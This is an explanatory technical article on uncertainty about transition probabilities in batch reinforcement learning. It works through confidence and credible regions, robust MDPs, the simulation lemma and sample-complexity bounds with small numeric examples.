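# Model uncertainty in reinforcement learning from limited data: how priors and sample size decide which environments are plausible

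## What does a learner not know after seeing only some transitions?

Reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn from experience to choose actions that earn reward over time. The standard model of the program's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. For a shopkeeper, the state might be the stock on the shelf, the action the size of the next order, and the reward the day's profit. The transition probabilities would then reflect how much customers are likely to buy. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

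A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the usual score for the stream is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The same quantity serves as an effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted return from each state, and it obeys a recursion that bears Richard Bellman's name:

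v(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

Here a is the action the policy takes in state s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve these equations and compute the best policy without learning from experience.

In batch reinforcement learning, the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and has only a fixed log of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there and the next state. This setting is common in medicine, agriculture and robotics, where experiments cost too much or take too long. The log may come from any policy, good or bad. For each state s and action a, the count n(s,a) is the number of times the log shows a taken in s. This count matters because those n(s,a) records are the learner's only evidence about what a does in s.

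### Ten transitions

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. From state s1, the only action leads to s1, s2 or s3, with true probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and sees only ten transitions, three to s1, two to s2 and five to s3. For simplicity, we set the rewards from s1 to zero and γ to 1, and give the three next states values of 0, 0 and 1. The value of acting is then the probability of reaching s3, which is truly 0.5.

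The nominal model is the learner's single best estimate of the environment, and the obvious way to get it is to take the observed frequencies as the probabilities. Here that gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which is exactly right, but the learner can't tell that it is. If the true probability of s3 were 0.3, five arrivals in ten would still occur about 10% of the time, compared with 25% when the probability is 0.5. That ratio of 2.4 to 1 is weak evidence against an environment in which the action is worth 40% less. Another sample from the same environment could also give a worse estimate. When the true probability is 0.5, 17% of datasets of ten transitions include seven or more arrivals at s3, and the nominal model's estimate of the action's value is then 0.7 or higher.

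The learner faces two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance in the environment. Even a learner who knew that the probability of s3 was exactly 0.5 could not predict the next transition, and no amount of data would change that. The other, called epistemic uncertainty, is about which environment is the true one, and more data reduces it. The standard error of the estimated probability of s3 falls from 0.16 after ten transitions to 0.05 after a hundred and 0.016 after a thousand.

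In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) call the variance due to chance "internal" and the variance due to errors in the estimated probabilities "parametric". They measured parametric variance using the records of a mail-order clothing company. For a firm with a million customers, internal variance matters little because chance differences between customers average out. Errors in the estimated probabilities do not, because the same wrong number enters the calculation for every customer. They divided 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers into 250 subsamples, estimated a 64-state environment from each, and computed the value of the firm's existing mailing policy in each environment. The full data gave $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, so there was almost no bias, but 95% of them fell between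 $26.59 and $30.49. They varied this much even though each used about 657,000 observations, far more than most batch problems offer for 64 states.

Ordinary planning ignores all of this and computes the best policy as if the nominal model were true. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described this as current practice and warned that it can seriously degrade performance; Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise start from the observation that optimal policies may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities. How bad can it get? A construction in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) shows there is no floor. There are two candidate environments and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns 0. Switching earns 1 in environment A and loses c in environment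 B. Say the learner gives A a probability of 95%, and c is 29. "Always switch" is the best policy in the environment that is almost certainly the true one, yet its expected reward per step is 0.95 − 0.05 × 29, or −0.5. Flipping a coin at each step loses half as much, and staying put loses nothing. (The unknown here is a reward, but a switch that leads to a good state in A and a terrible one in B would have the same effect.)

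### How errors in probability become errors in value

The standard tool for turning an error in the model into an error in value is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it with its constants. Take two environments with the same states, actions and rewards, the rewards lying between 0 and 1. Measure the gap between two sets of next-state probabilities by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. If that distance is at most ε in every state, then the values of any one policy in the two environments differ by at most

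γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from a single step. An L1 distance of ε means that ε/2 of the probability is on the wrong next states. In the worst case, those states have value 0 and the correct ones have the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). The other factor arises because the same error can recur at every later step. Errors in the rewards are multiplied only by this second factor, which is why researchers who study model uncertainty focus mostly on transitions.

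Lobel and Parr also prove a sharper bound, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)), for the same situation. Some numbers for both:

| Discount factor γ | L1 error ε | Largest possible value | Original bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 18 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

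An L1 error of 0.4 is ordinary. In the ten-transition example, a learner that sees seven arrivals at s3 instead of the expected five has an error of at least 0.4.

In two of these rows, the original bound exceeds the largest possible value, so it is uninformative. This happens because the old proof double-counts error. It adds a new error of ε at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds 100% of the probability, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two environments' state distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so it can shrink toward zero but never below it. They also show that their bound cannot be improved, by constructing two environments that attain it. In the first, a state gives a reward of 1 forever, and in the second, the same state has probability ε/2 per step of moving to a state that gives a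 reward of 0 forever.

The squared horizon is still real for small errors, because the original bound is the linear approximation to the sharper one when ε is small. The two bounds nearly agree there, as the first row shows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still proves the lemma as a standard step. It concludes from the tightness result that progress has to come from how one learns the model, since further analysis of the gap can improve the bound only a little.

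But the lemma describes a worst case, and errors can be smaller in real environments. In the catalogue data, the standard deviation of the estimated value, as a share of that value, was 3.6% at γ = 0.5 and 3.3% at γ = 0.98, and rose to 5.3% only at γ = 0.996. A customer whom the model wrongly moves to the next state usually ends up in one that is only slightly better or worse, whereas the lemma also covers cases where the wrong state is much worse.

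### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

So far the policy has been fixed. A learner that searches for the best policy has a further problem, because it tends to choose policies whose value it overestimates.

In the simplest case, given by Mannor and colleagues, two actions both have random rewards with mean zero, and the learner estimates each mean from n samples and picks the larger estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, but the larger of the two averages about 0.18 when n = 10 and the standard deviation is 1 per sample. The same thing happens in the running example if the learner has three actions instead of one, each with a true value of 0.5 and ten transitions in the log. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.63, since an action tends to come out on top partly because its ten transitions were lucky.

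Smith and Winkler (2006) named the phenomenon in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is then overestimated by 0.85 on average. This gap grows to 1.54 for ten independent options and 2.51 for a hundred. An environment with 20 states and two actions has more than a million deterministic policies. Their estimates are far from independent, so these figures don't apply directly, but an optimiser still has many policies among which to find one that is overestimated by chance. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about learned models in general, that even a model that is highly accurate on its training data has errors an optimiser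 can exploit.

Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the nominal model can fall short of the truly best policy by at most twice the simulation lemma's bound. The factor of two arises because the nominal model's value estimates may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the one the learner chose.

Mannor and colleagues propose splitting the log, then choosing the policy on one half and evaluating it on the other. This removes the selection bias from the estimate but does not improve the policy, and they say they have no solution to that problem. With ten transitions per action, splitting also leaves only about five for choosing the policy and five for evaluating it.

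### Planning against a set of environments

The alternative is to stop relying on a single model. The learner keeps a plausible set, the environments it still guards against, which papers also call an ambiguity set or an uncertainty set. Usually it draws the set around the nominal model, one piece for each state and action:

P(s,a) = { p : ‖p − p̄(s,a)‖₁ ≤ ψ(s,a) }

Here p̄(s,a) is the nominal probability vector, p is any other probability vector over next states, and the radius ψ(s,a) is the largest distance from p̄(s,a) at which the learner still considers p. The radius might come from a confidence region, which uses only the data, or from a credible region, which also uses prior knowledge.

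In a robust MDP, a policy's score is its performance in the worst environment in the set, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest score. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973. Early work took the set as given. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) shows how to use the observation history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then find the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. Performance within each environment is still averaged over chance outcomes. The pessimism applies only to which environment is true, so Ho and colleagues describe the decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

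To compute the answer, Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui put a minimum inside the Bellman recursion:

v(s) ← max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

A robust planner evaluates each action under the member of the set that gives it the lowest value, then takes the action with the highest worst-case value. In the running example, an L1 radius of ψ allows a share ψ/2 of the probability to move, and the worst shift moves it from s3, which is worth 1, to a state worth 0. The worst-case value is therefore 0.5 − ψ/2, or 0.3 for a radius of 0.4. Suppose a second action, tried less often, has a nominal value of 0.6 and a radius of 0.8. Its worst-case value is 0.2, so the robust planner takes the first action, while a nominal planner takes the second.

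Repeating the update over all states converges to a unique robust value function, just as the ordinary recursion converges to the ordinary value function. With suitable sets of transition probabilities, the extra computation is small, a logarithmic factor according to Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The opponent in this recursion could pick new probabilities on every visit to a state, whereas a real environment's probabilities stay fixed. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this difference does not change the optimal worst-case value in infinite-horizon discounted problems.

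All this depends on the shape of the plausible set. A set is rectangular if the opponent can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The recursion handles one state at a time, so it needs the choices in different states to be independent. Ho and colleagues note that without this independence, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time), and the best policy may have to be randomised and depend on the whole history. A looser version, the s-rectangular set, keeps the choices independent between states but links them across the actions within each state. It is typically less pessimistic, though its optimal policies may have to be randomised.

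Assuming independence can be badly wrong, as Iyengar acknowledges. Suppose success takes two steps, the first works with probability θ, the second works with probability 1 − θ, and the learner knows only that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of success is θ(1 − θ), which is never below 0.21. A rectangular set doesn't require both steps to share one θ, so the opponent can use 0.3 for the first step and 0.7 for the second. The worst-case chance of success then drops to 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which is lower than in any possible environment. Researchers mostly accept this loss because they know of no efficient method that works for every non-rectangular set, though Ho and colleagues cite work on particular ones that are tractable.

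### A set too small and a set too large

The goal is a safe return estimate, a number that the policy's true return will equal or exceed with a stated probability, say 95%. A robust MDP provides one whenever the plausible set contains the true environment with that probability, because a policy's worst return over the set cannot be higher than its return in any member. This holds for every policy at once, including whichever one the search picks, so the optimiser's curse does not invalidate the guarantee. Petrik and Russell (2019), in an earlier version of *Beyond Confidence Regions*, point out that even a low estimate is useful, since it can prompt the people in charge to collect more data, improve the model or keep the policy they already have.

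The table below shows how the choice of radius affects the estimate in the running example. The middle column gives the estimate from the ten transitions seen. The last column gives the share of all possible ten-transition datasets for which the same procedure would produce an estimate above the true value of 0.5.

| Radius ψ | Estimate from counts 3, 2, 5 | Datasets that give too high an estimate |
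|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 37.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 17.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

A radius of 0 gives the nominal model, which predicts a higher return than the environment yields more than a third of the time. At a radius of 0.2, the learner plans for the worst case, but its guaranteed return is still too high in one dataset out of six. This error is arguably worse because the return was supposed to be guaranteed.

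At the other extreme, a radius of 1 is completely safe but useless. Russel and Petrik note that a safe estimate is always available by assuming the lowest reward in the environment at every step forever. With a long horizon, even a small radius can bring a learner close to that estimate. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step in the nominal model has a nominal value of 100 when γ = 0.99. If the environment also has a dead end with a reward of 0, a radius of 0.1 lets the opponent move 5% of the probability there at each step, which lowers the robust value to 16.8. If the set is wide enough to do this to every policy, their worst-case values are all close to the minimum, and the robust planner has little basis for choosing between them.

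## How large is the plausible set when only the data are used?

So far the radius of the plausible set has been a free choice. The frequentist approach bases it on how far observed frequencies can differ from the true probabilities by chance. If the difference exceeds the radius in at most 5% of datasets, whatever the true probabilities are, the set is a 95% confidence region. This approach doesn't require a prior over environments.

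### The standard set, step by step

Russel and Petrik call the usual result the Hoeffding confidence region and derive it from three facts.

The first concerns the L1 distance, which is exactly twice the largest gap, over all groups of next states (such as "s1 or s2"), between the share of transitions that landed in a group and the group's true probability. In the running example, a log with frequencies of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) is at an L1 distance of 0.4 from the truth, and the largest gap is the 0.2 by which s3 is over-represented. The factor of two arises because the L1 distance counts both the excess in one group and the equal shortfall in the remaining states.

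For a fixed group, each transition either lands in it or doesn't, so the log is like a series of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed share after n tosses exceeds the true probability by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). An L1 distance of ψ requires a gap of ψ/2 in some group, and the probability of such a gap in any one group is at most exp(−nψ²/2).

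But the learner can't know in advance which group will show the largest gap, so it has to guard against all of them. S possible next states form 2^S groups. (Two of these, the empty group and the full one, never show a gap, so 2^S − 2 would do.) The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, which statisticians call the union bound, so the L1 distance reaches ψ with probability at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2). The same reasoning applies across the environment's S × A state-action pairs. If the learner accepts a total failure probability of δ, each pair gets a share of δ/(SA). Solving for the radius gives

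ψ(s,a) = √( (2 / n(s,a)) · log( S A 2^S / δ ) )

where log is the natural logarithm. Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published the underlying inequality in 2003, in a slightly sharper form that Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate. The sharper form shrinks the radius when no group of next states has a true probability near one half. If the most evenly balanced group has a probability of 0.1, for example, the saving is 15%. The learner can't claim it without knowing something about the true probabilities, and in the running example there is nothing to claim, because s3 has a probability of exactly one half.

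For that example, with a single state-action pair, three next states and 90% confidence, the formula reduces to √((2/n) log 80). The table assumes the observed frequencies stay at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) as n grows.

| Transitions n | Radius ψ | Worst-case value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.45 |

After ten transitions, five of them to s3, the learner can guarantee only that the probability of moving to s3 is at least 3%. Making the radius ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

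The radius of 0.94 is larger than this example needs. The frequencies from ten transitions differ from the true probabilities by more than 0.94 in about 0.4% of datasets, although the learner was prepared to accept 10%. A radius of 0.6 would have kept the failure rate within 10% and raised the worst-case value from 0.03 to 0.2. But calculating that radius requires knowing the true probabilities, while the formula has to hold for every possible set of probabilities. Its derivation also makes the radius larger than necessary in two places. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a heavily biased coin as for a fair one, and the union bound adds up the failure chances of groups that mostly fail together.

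### What a large state space costs

For an environment with 20 states and two actions, at 95% confidence, the logarithm is 20.5, of which 13.9 comes from the 2^S term. A radius of 0.1 then takes about 4,100 transitions for each state-action pair, or 164,000 in total if the data cover the pairs evenly. With 40 states, it takes about 7,000 per pair and 560,000 in total. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of states, as Russel and Petrik note. Even a radius of 0.1 allows an error in value of up to 83 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that frequentist guarantees need no prior, but without one they may require an excessive amount of data.

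The 2^S in the standard formula is the likely reason the plausible set is so large, and a better proof mostly can't remove it, as *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) shows. The paper starts from the same worst case as the simulation lemma, in which the error in the expected next value is proportional to the L1 distance. An L1 set of the right radius therefore limits the error for every value function at once, but this takes more data as the number of states grows. When all S next states are equally likely, the L1 error after many samples averages about √(2(S − 1)/(πn)). With 20 states, that average falls to 0.1 only after about 1,200 transitions, so no radius that is valid for every distribution could reach 0.1 with fewer. The standard formula requires 4,100, so better proofs could reduce the number of transitions by a factor of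 about three at most.

In 2017, Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia published a lemma that bounded the L1 error in estimated transition probabilities without depending on the number of states. According to the lemma, about 600 transitions from a single state-action pair would be enough to keep the error within 0.1 at 95% confidence. But with 20 equally likely next states, the average error after 600 transitions is 0.14. Qian and colleagues wrote their note to show that the lemma fails for this reason.

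### Better inequalities for the same data

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. A rare event fluctuates much less than a fair coin, and Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this by bringing in the variance σ². For outcomes between 0 and 1, its margin of error is

√( 2σ² log(1/δ) / n ) + 2 log(1/δ) / (3n)

For an event with probability 0.01, this bound is 0.010 after 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, compared with 0.039 for Hoeffding's. For an event with probability 0.5, it is 0.041, slightly worse than Hoeffding's because of the extra term.

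But the learner doesn't know the variance either. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys these inequalities for statistical model checking, which tries to verify properties of a system from samples of its behaviour. It proves that if the learner assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, Bernstein gives a wider interval than Hoeffding. Versions of Bernstein that estimate the variance from the data do better only when the probability is well away from one half and, in practice, the sample is large.

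Bernstein's inequality did not tighten the data-only sets in tests with 100 samples per state-action pair, which is too few for its variance term to help. Russel and Petrik had suggested that it probably could tighten them. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) compared Bernstein and Hoeffding sets on four problems, and the Bernstein set never gave the higher guaranteed return. On an inventory problem at 95% confidence, the guarantee was 184 with the Hoeffding set and 110 with the Bernstein set. On the standard RiverSwim benchmark, both sets gave exactly 490.18, probably because both were so wide that the guarantee had fallen to its minimum.

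With small samples, there is more to gain from methods designed for coin flips. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every probability under which a result as extreme as the observed one would not be too surprising. For five arrivals in ten tries at 90% confidence, it runs from 0.22 to 0.78, while Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for frequencies near 0 or 1, and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval for frequencies near one half. Both methods handle one transition probability at a time, so a learner using them must divide δ among all the transitions in the environment.

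A third approach changes the shape of the set. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the observed frequencies p̂ and a candidate p is

D(p̂ ‖ p) = Σ p̂(s′) log( p̂(s′) / p(s′) )

If p were the true distribution, the chance of seeing frequencies p̂ in n samples would be roughly exp(−nD), where D is the KL divergence of p̂ from p. A KL ball around the data therefore contains the candidates under which the data would not be too improbable. Its radius depends heavily on how tight the proven bound is. For three next states, 100 transitions and 90% confidence, the formula in *Optimal Confidence Regions for the Multinomial Parameter* (2020) that follows from Sanov's theorem gives a radius of 0.16. A more careful count of the possible frequency tables, called the "method of types", gives 0.11, and the recursive bound of Mardia and colleagues gives 0.063.

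The different shape doesn't help in the running example. After 100 transitions, the worst-case value is 0.33 with the tightest of these KL balls, slightly below the 0.35 from the L1 set. If all 100 transitions had gone to s3, the L1 set would have the same radius as before and a worst case of 0.85. The KL ball would give 0.94, because an environment that sends even 10% of transitions elsewhere would almost never produce a hundred arrivals in a row. After 1,000 such transitions, the worst case would be 0.953 with the L1 set and 0.993 with the KL ball. KL sets therefore suit environments whose actions nearly always have the same outcome.

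Because p̂ is the first argument of the divergence, the ball includes environments that give some probability to next states that don't appear in the log. If p came first, the divergence would be infinite for any such environment, and the learner would rule out every unseen next state after a single transition.

KL balls were in use for the transition probabilities of Markov chains before this. *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications* (2013) constructs them to hold simultaneously at every sample size up to n, which a learner needs if it looks at the data as they arrive. However, the radius has to grow with the number of possible next states under this measure too. Mardia and colleagues note that for k equally likely next states and n at least 15k, the expected divergence is at least (k − 1)/(2n).

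### Assumptions that shrink the set

Larger savings come from knowing something about the environment. The 2^S term is there because any group of next states might turn out to matter. Suppose the learner knows how the states rank in value. In an inventory problem, for instance, more stock may never be worth less, and in a medical one, a sicker patient may never have better prospects. The worst case then always moves probability from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so the only groups that matter are "the best state", "the two best states" and so on. There are at most S of these, and the radius becomes

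ψ(s,a) = √( (2 / n(s,a)) · log( S² A / δ ) )

With 20 states, two actions and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.1 now requires 1,940 transitions per state-action pair instead of 4,110. With 200 states, it requires 2,860 instead of 29,500.

Russel and Petrik, who derived this monotone-value set, state the result as a bound on the L1 distance itself. That claim is too strong, because the L1 error grows with the square root of the number of states whatever the learner knows about values. Their proof covers only the ranked groups, so the smaller radius is safe only if the value function is monotone, and the planning algorithm must be prevented from producing one that isn't. They call the monotonicity assumption restrictive and introduce it to find out how much a better inequality could gain at most. For the same reason, they also use the set in experiments where nothing ensures monotonicity, and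 its guarantee does not apply there.

Knowing which transitions are possible helps about as much. If each action can lead to only three known next states, 2^S becomes 2³, and the requirement falls to 1,750 transitions per pair with 20 states and 2,210 with 200. Meggendorfer and colleagues go further for tasks where the only goal is to reach a target state eventually. Some groups of states have the property that a policy can stay inside the group and get from any member to any other. All members then have the same chance of reaching the target, so the exact probabilities of moving around inside the group are irrelevant, and the learner can spend its whole error budget on transitions that leave it. Together with the better intervals, such savings cut the number of samples by up to a factor of one hundred. (With a discounted return this particular shortcut fails, because time spent wandering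 inside the group costs reward.)

The literature is inconsistent about whether inference that uses a list of impossible transitions is still inference from the data alone. Behzadian and colleagues treat the list as part of the prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues call having the same list a "grey-box" setting, and they reject Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for a general system. In both cases, the list comes from outside the log. A learner can try to infer the list from the log, but to conclude that an unseen transition is impossible, it has to assume a limit on how small a non-zero probability can be. Even the standard formula requires knowledge of this kind, because it takes the number of possible next states as given. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer point out that without any restriction on the number of outcomes, no distribution-free bound on the estimation error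 exists. The best remaining option is a bound whose size depends on the observed data.

These assumptions are therefore a form of prior knowledge. They divide environments into possible and impossible without making any possible one more likely than another, and the guarantee holds in every possible environment. This is an advantage over a prior, which requires choosing weights. The disadvantage is that data can't correct an assumption that wrongly rules out a transition. Such an assumption amounts to a prior probability of zero, which stays at zero even if the transition appears in the log, whereas a prior probability of one in a thousand could rise.

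### The limit for any method without a prior

All of these sets come from particular inequalities, so a better method might need far less data. Minimax theory limits how far the requirement can fall by bounding the number of samples that the best possible method needs in the hardest environment. The cleanest results assume a simulator, or "generative model", which the learner can query for any state and action any number of times. This avoids the problem of logs that contain little or no data on some state-action pairs.

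Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved the first upper and lower bounds that match in every quantity of interest. To estimate the best achievable value for every state and action to within ε, with rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples has to be of the order of

S A log(S A / δ) / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

and a learner that builds the nominal model and plans in it needs no more than that, apart from a constant factor. Put the other way round, and leaving out constants and logarithms, n samples per pair allow an error of about 1/√((1 − γ)³ n). With 1,000 samples per pair, that is 1 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 32 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99.

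The environments that attain Lobel and Parr's bound also show why learning over long horizons takes so much data. In them, a state gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it for good. With γ = 0.99, the state's value is 50 if the chance of leaving is 1% per step and 34 if it is 2%. In 100 samples, the learner would see one exit on average in the first case and two in the second, so it can hardly tell the cases apart, even though the value is a third lower in the second. Azar and colleagues build their lower bound from environments of this type, in which states mostly lead back to themselves.

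Substituting the L1 radius into the simulation lemma gives a sample requirement that grows like S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is too large by a factor of about S/(1 − γ). For 20 states and γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 2,000, before constants. The proof by Azar and colleagues removes the factor S by controlling the error for only the optimal value function, which is unknown but doesn't depend on the samples, so the bound doesn't have to cover 2^S groups. It removes the factor 1/(1 − γ) with Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance at each step, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses the maximum fluctuation. The variances, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most 1/(1 − γ)², so the fluctuations can't be at their maximum at every step. Bernstein's inequality is therefore essential to the theory, even though it didn't improve the plausible sets at 100 samples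 per pair.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) traces later developments in this line of work. For a long time, the sharp results applied only above an enormous sample size, and theorists have only recently extended them to smaller samples for several of the main types of MDP. Methods that estimate a model and then plan in it now attain the optimal rate even when data are very scarce, whether the data come from a simulator, a fixed log or interaction with the environment. Many standard versions of Q-learning, which estimates values without building a model, fall short of that rate in some regimes.

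The lower bound applies to methods that must succeed, with probability 1 − δ, in every environment of the difficult class. A learner with good reason to think its environment is outside that class can use fewer samples, but it will fail more often if it is wrong.

### How fast the radius should shrink

Everything so far assumes a finite list of states. If the next state can be any real number, the L1 distance stops working, because a finite sample and a continuous distribution have no probability in common, and the distance between them is 2 however much data the learner collects. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, extends the guarantees to such environments. (Borel spaces are a very general class that includes both finite lists and continuous quantities.)

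Unlike in the batch problem, the next state here is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, and only the distribution of the disturbance is unknown. For the shopkeeper, the disturbance is demand, and tomorrow's stock can be calculated from today's stock, the order and the demand. The learner can therefore use each day's record to learn about every state and action, not just one pair. The theory also requires that the samples of the disturbance be independent, that costs be bounded, and that both costs and dynamics be continuous. The plausible set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one.

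The radius has to shrink to zero as the sample grows, or the robust policy may never approach the best one. But it also has to stay above the distance by which samples typically differ from the truth, or the robust value is no longer a guarantee. A radius fixed at 0.1 would fail the first requirement, and in the finite case, a radius that shrinks like 1/n would fail the second, because sampling error shrinks only like 1/√n. Ramani proves that if the radius is between these two limits and the sample is large enough, then with the chosen confidence, the robust policy is within a set tolerance of the best and its true cost is no higher than the robust estimate, from every starting state. This result requires stronger smoothness conditions, including one that keeps small differences between states from growing faster than discounting shrinks them.

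The amount of data needed to shrink the plausible set depends on the dimension of the disturbance. Ramani's worked example uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. With a one-dimensional disturbance, the set's radius can shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. With m ≥ 3 dimensions, the radius shrinks only like N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten.

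Ramani gives a small finite example in which more data never make the nominal model's predicted cost a reliable upper bound on the true cost of its policy. The predicted cost is at least as high as the true cost with probability exactly 0.5 for every odd sample size. For even sample sizes, the probability falls from 0.75 with two samples towards 0.5. This doesn't contradict the minimax results, which concern the size of the error, because a nominal model can be as accurate as the data allow and still underestimate its policy's cost half the time.

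A practical weakness of the Wasserstein radius is that, to calculate it, the learner must already know something about the tails of the distribution it is trying to learn. The formula requires the distribution of the disturbance to have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and its constants depend on how light the tails are.

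## How does prior knowledge change the plausible set?

The assumptions considered so far only sort environments into possible and impossible. A Bayesian prior also gives each possible environment a probability. The data then raise the probability of environments in which the log was likely and lower that of the others, producing the posterior. A plausible set built from the posterior is a credible region, which contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 90%.

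### A prior as imaginary counts

The usual prior for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter α(s′) for each possible next state, and its density at a vector p is proportional to

Π p(s′)^(α(s′) − 1)

where the product runs over all next states. The probability of a log with counts n(s′) is proportional to Π p(s′)^n(s′). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the exponents add, and the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α(s′) + n(s′). Updating therefore means adding the counts in the log to the parameters. Each α(s′) acts like a number of transitions to s′ that the learner imagines having seen beforehand, and their sum α₀ measures how strong the prior is.

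In the running example, Russel and Petrik use the prior (1, 1, 1), under which every probability vector is equally likely. Adding the log's counts, (3, 2, 5), gives a posterior with parameters (4, 3, 6). Dividing by their total of 13 gives the posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The three imaginary transitions have pulled the estimate for s3 from the observed 0.5 towards the prior's 1/3. In general,

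posterior mean = α₀/(α₀ + n) × prior mean + n/(α₀ + n) × observed frequency

and if the posterior mean of a transition probability is m, its standard deviation is √( m(1 − m) / (α₀ + n + 1) ). For s3, that is 0.13.

### From a posterior to a radius

No simple formula gives the radius of a credible region, so Russel and Petrik compute it by sampling. For each state and action, the algorithm draws many probability vectors from the posterior and uses their average as the nominal model. It then measures the L1 distance of each sample from that average and takes the required quantile as the radius. For a 90% region with a single state-action pair, the radius is the distance that 90% of the samples do not exceed. With S × A pairs, each gets a failure probability of δ/(SA), as in the frequentist formula. The method needs only samples, so it works with any posterior that standard software such as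 Stan can sample from.

For the posterior (4, 3, 6), the 90% radius is about 0.51, and the worst-case value of acting is 0.46 − 0.51/2, or 0.21. The frequentist set had a radius of 0.94 and a worst-case value of 0.03.

Three imaginary transitions can't explain a gap that large. Most of it arises because the Hoeffding formula has to hold for every possible distribution, while the sampled quantile applies only to the posterior at hand. In this example, the Hoeffding radius stays about 1.6 times as large even after the prior has stopped mattering, so it takes about 2.5 times as many transitions to reach the same radius. The credible region needs fewer transitions because it gives a different guarantee, in which the 90% is a probability over environments, weighted by the prior.

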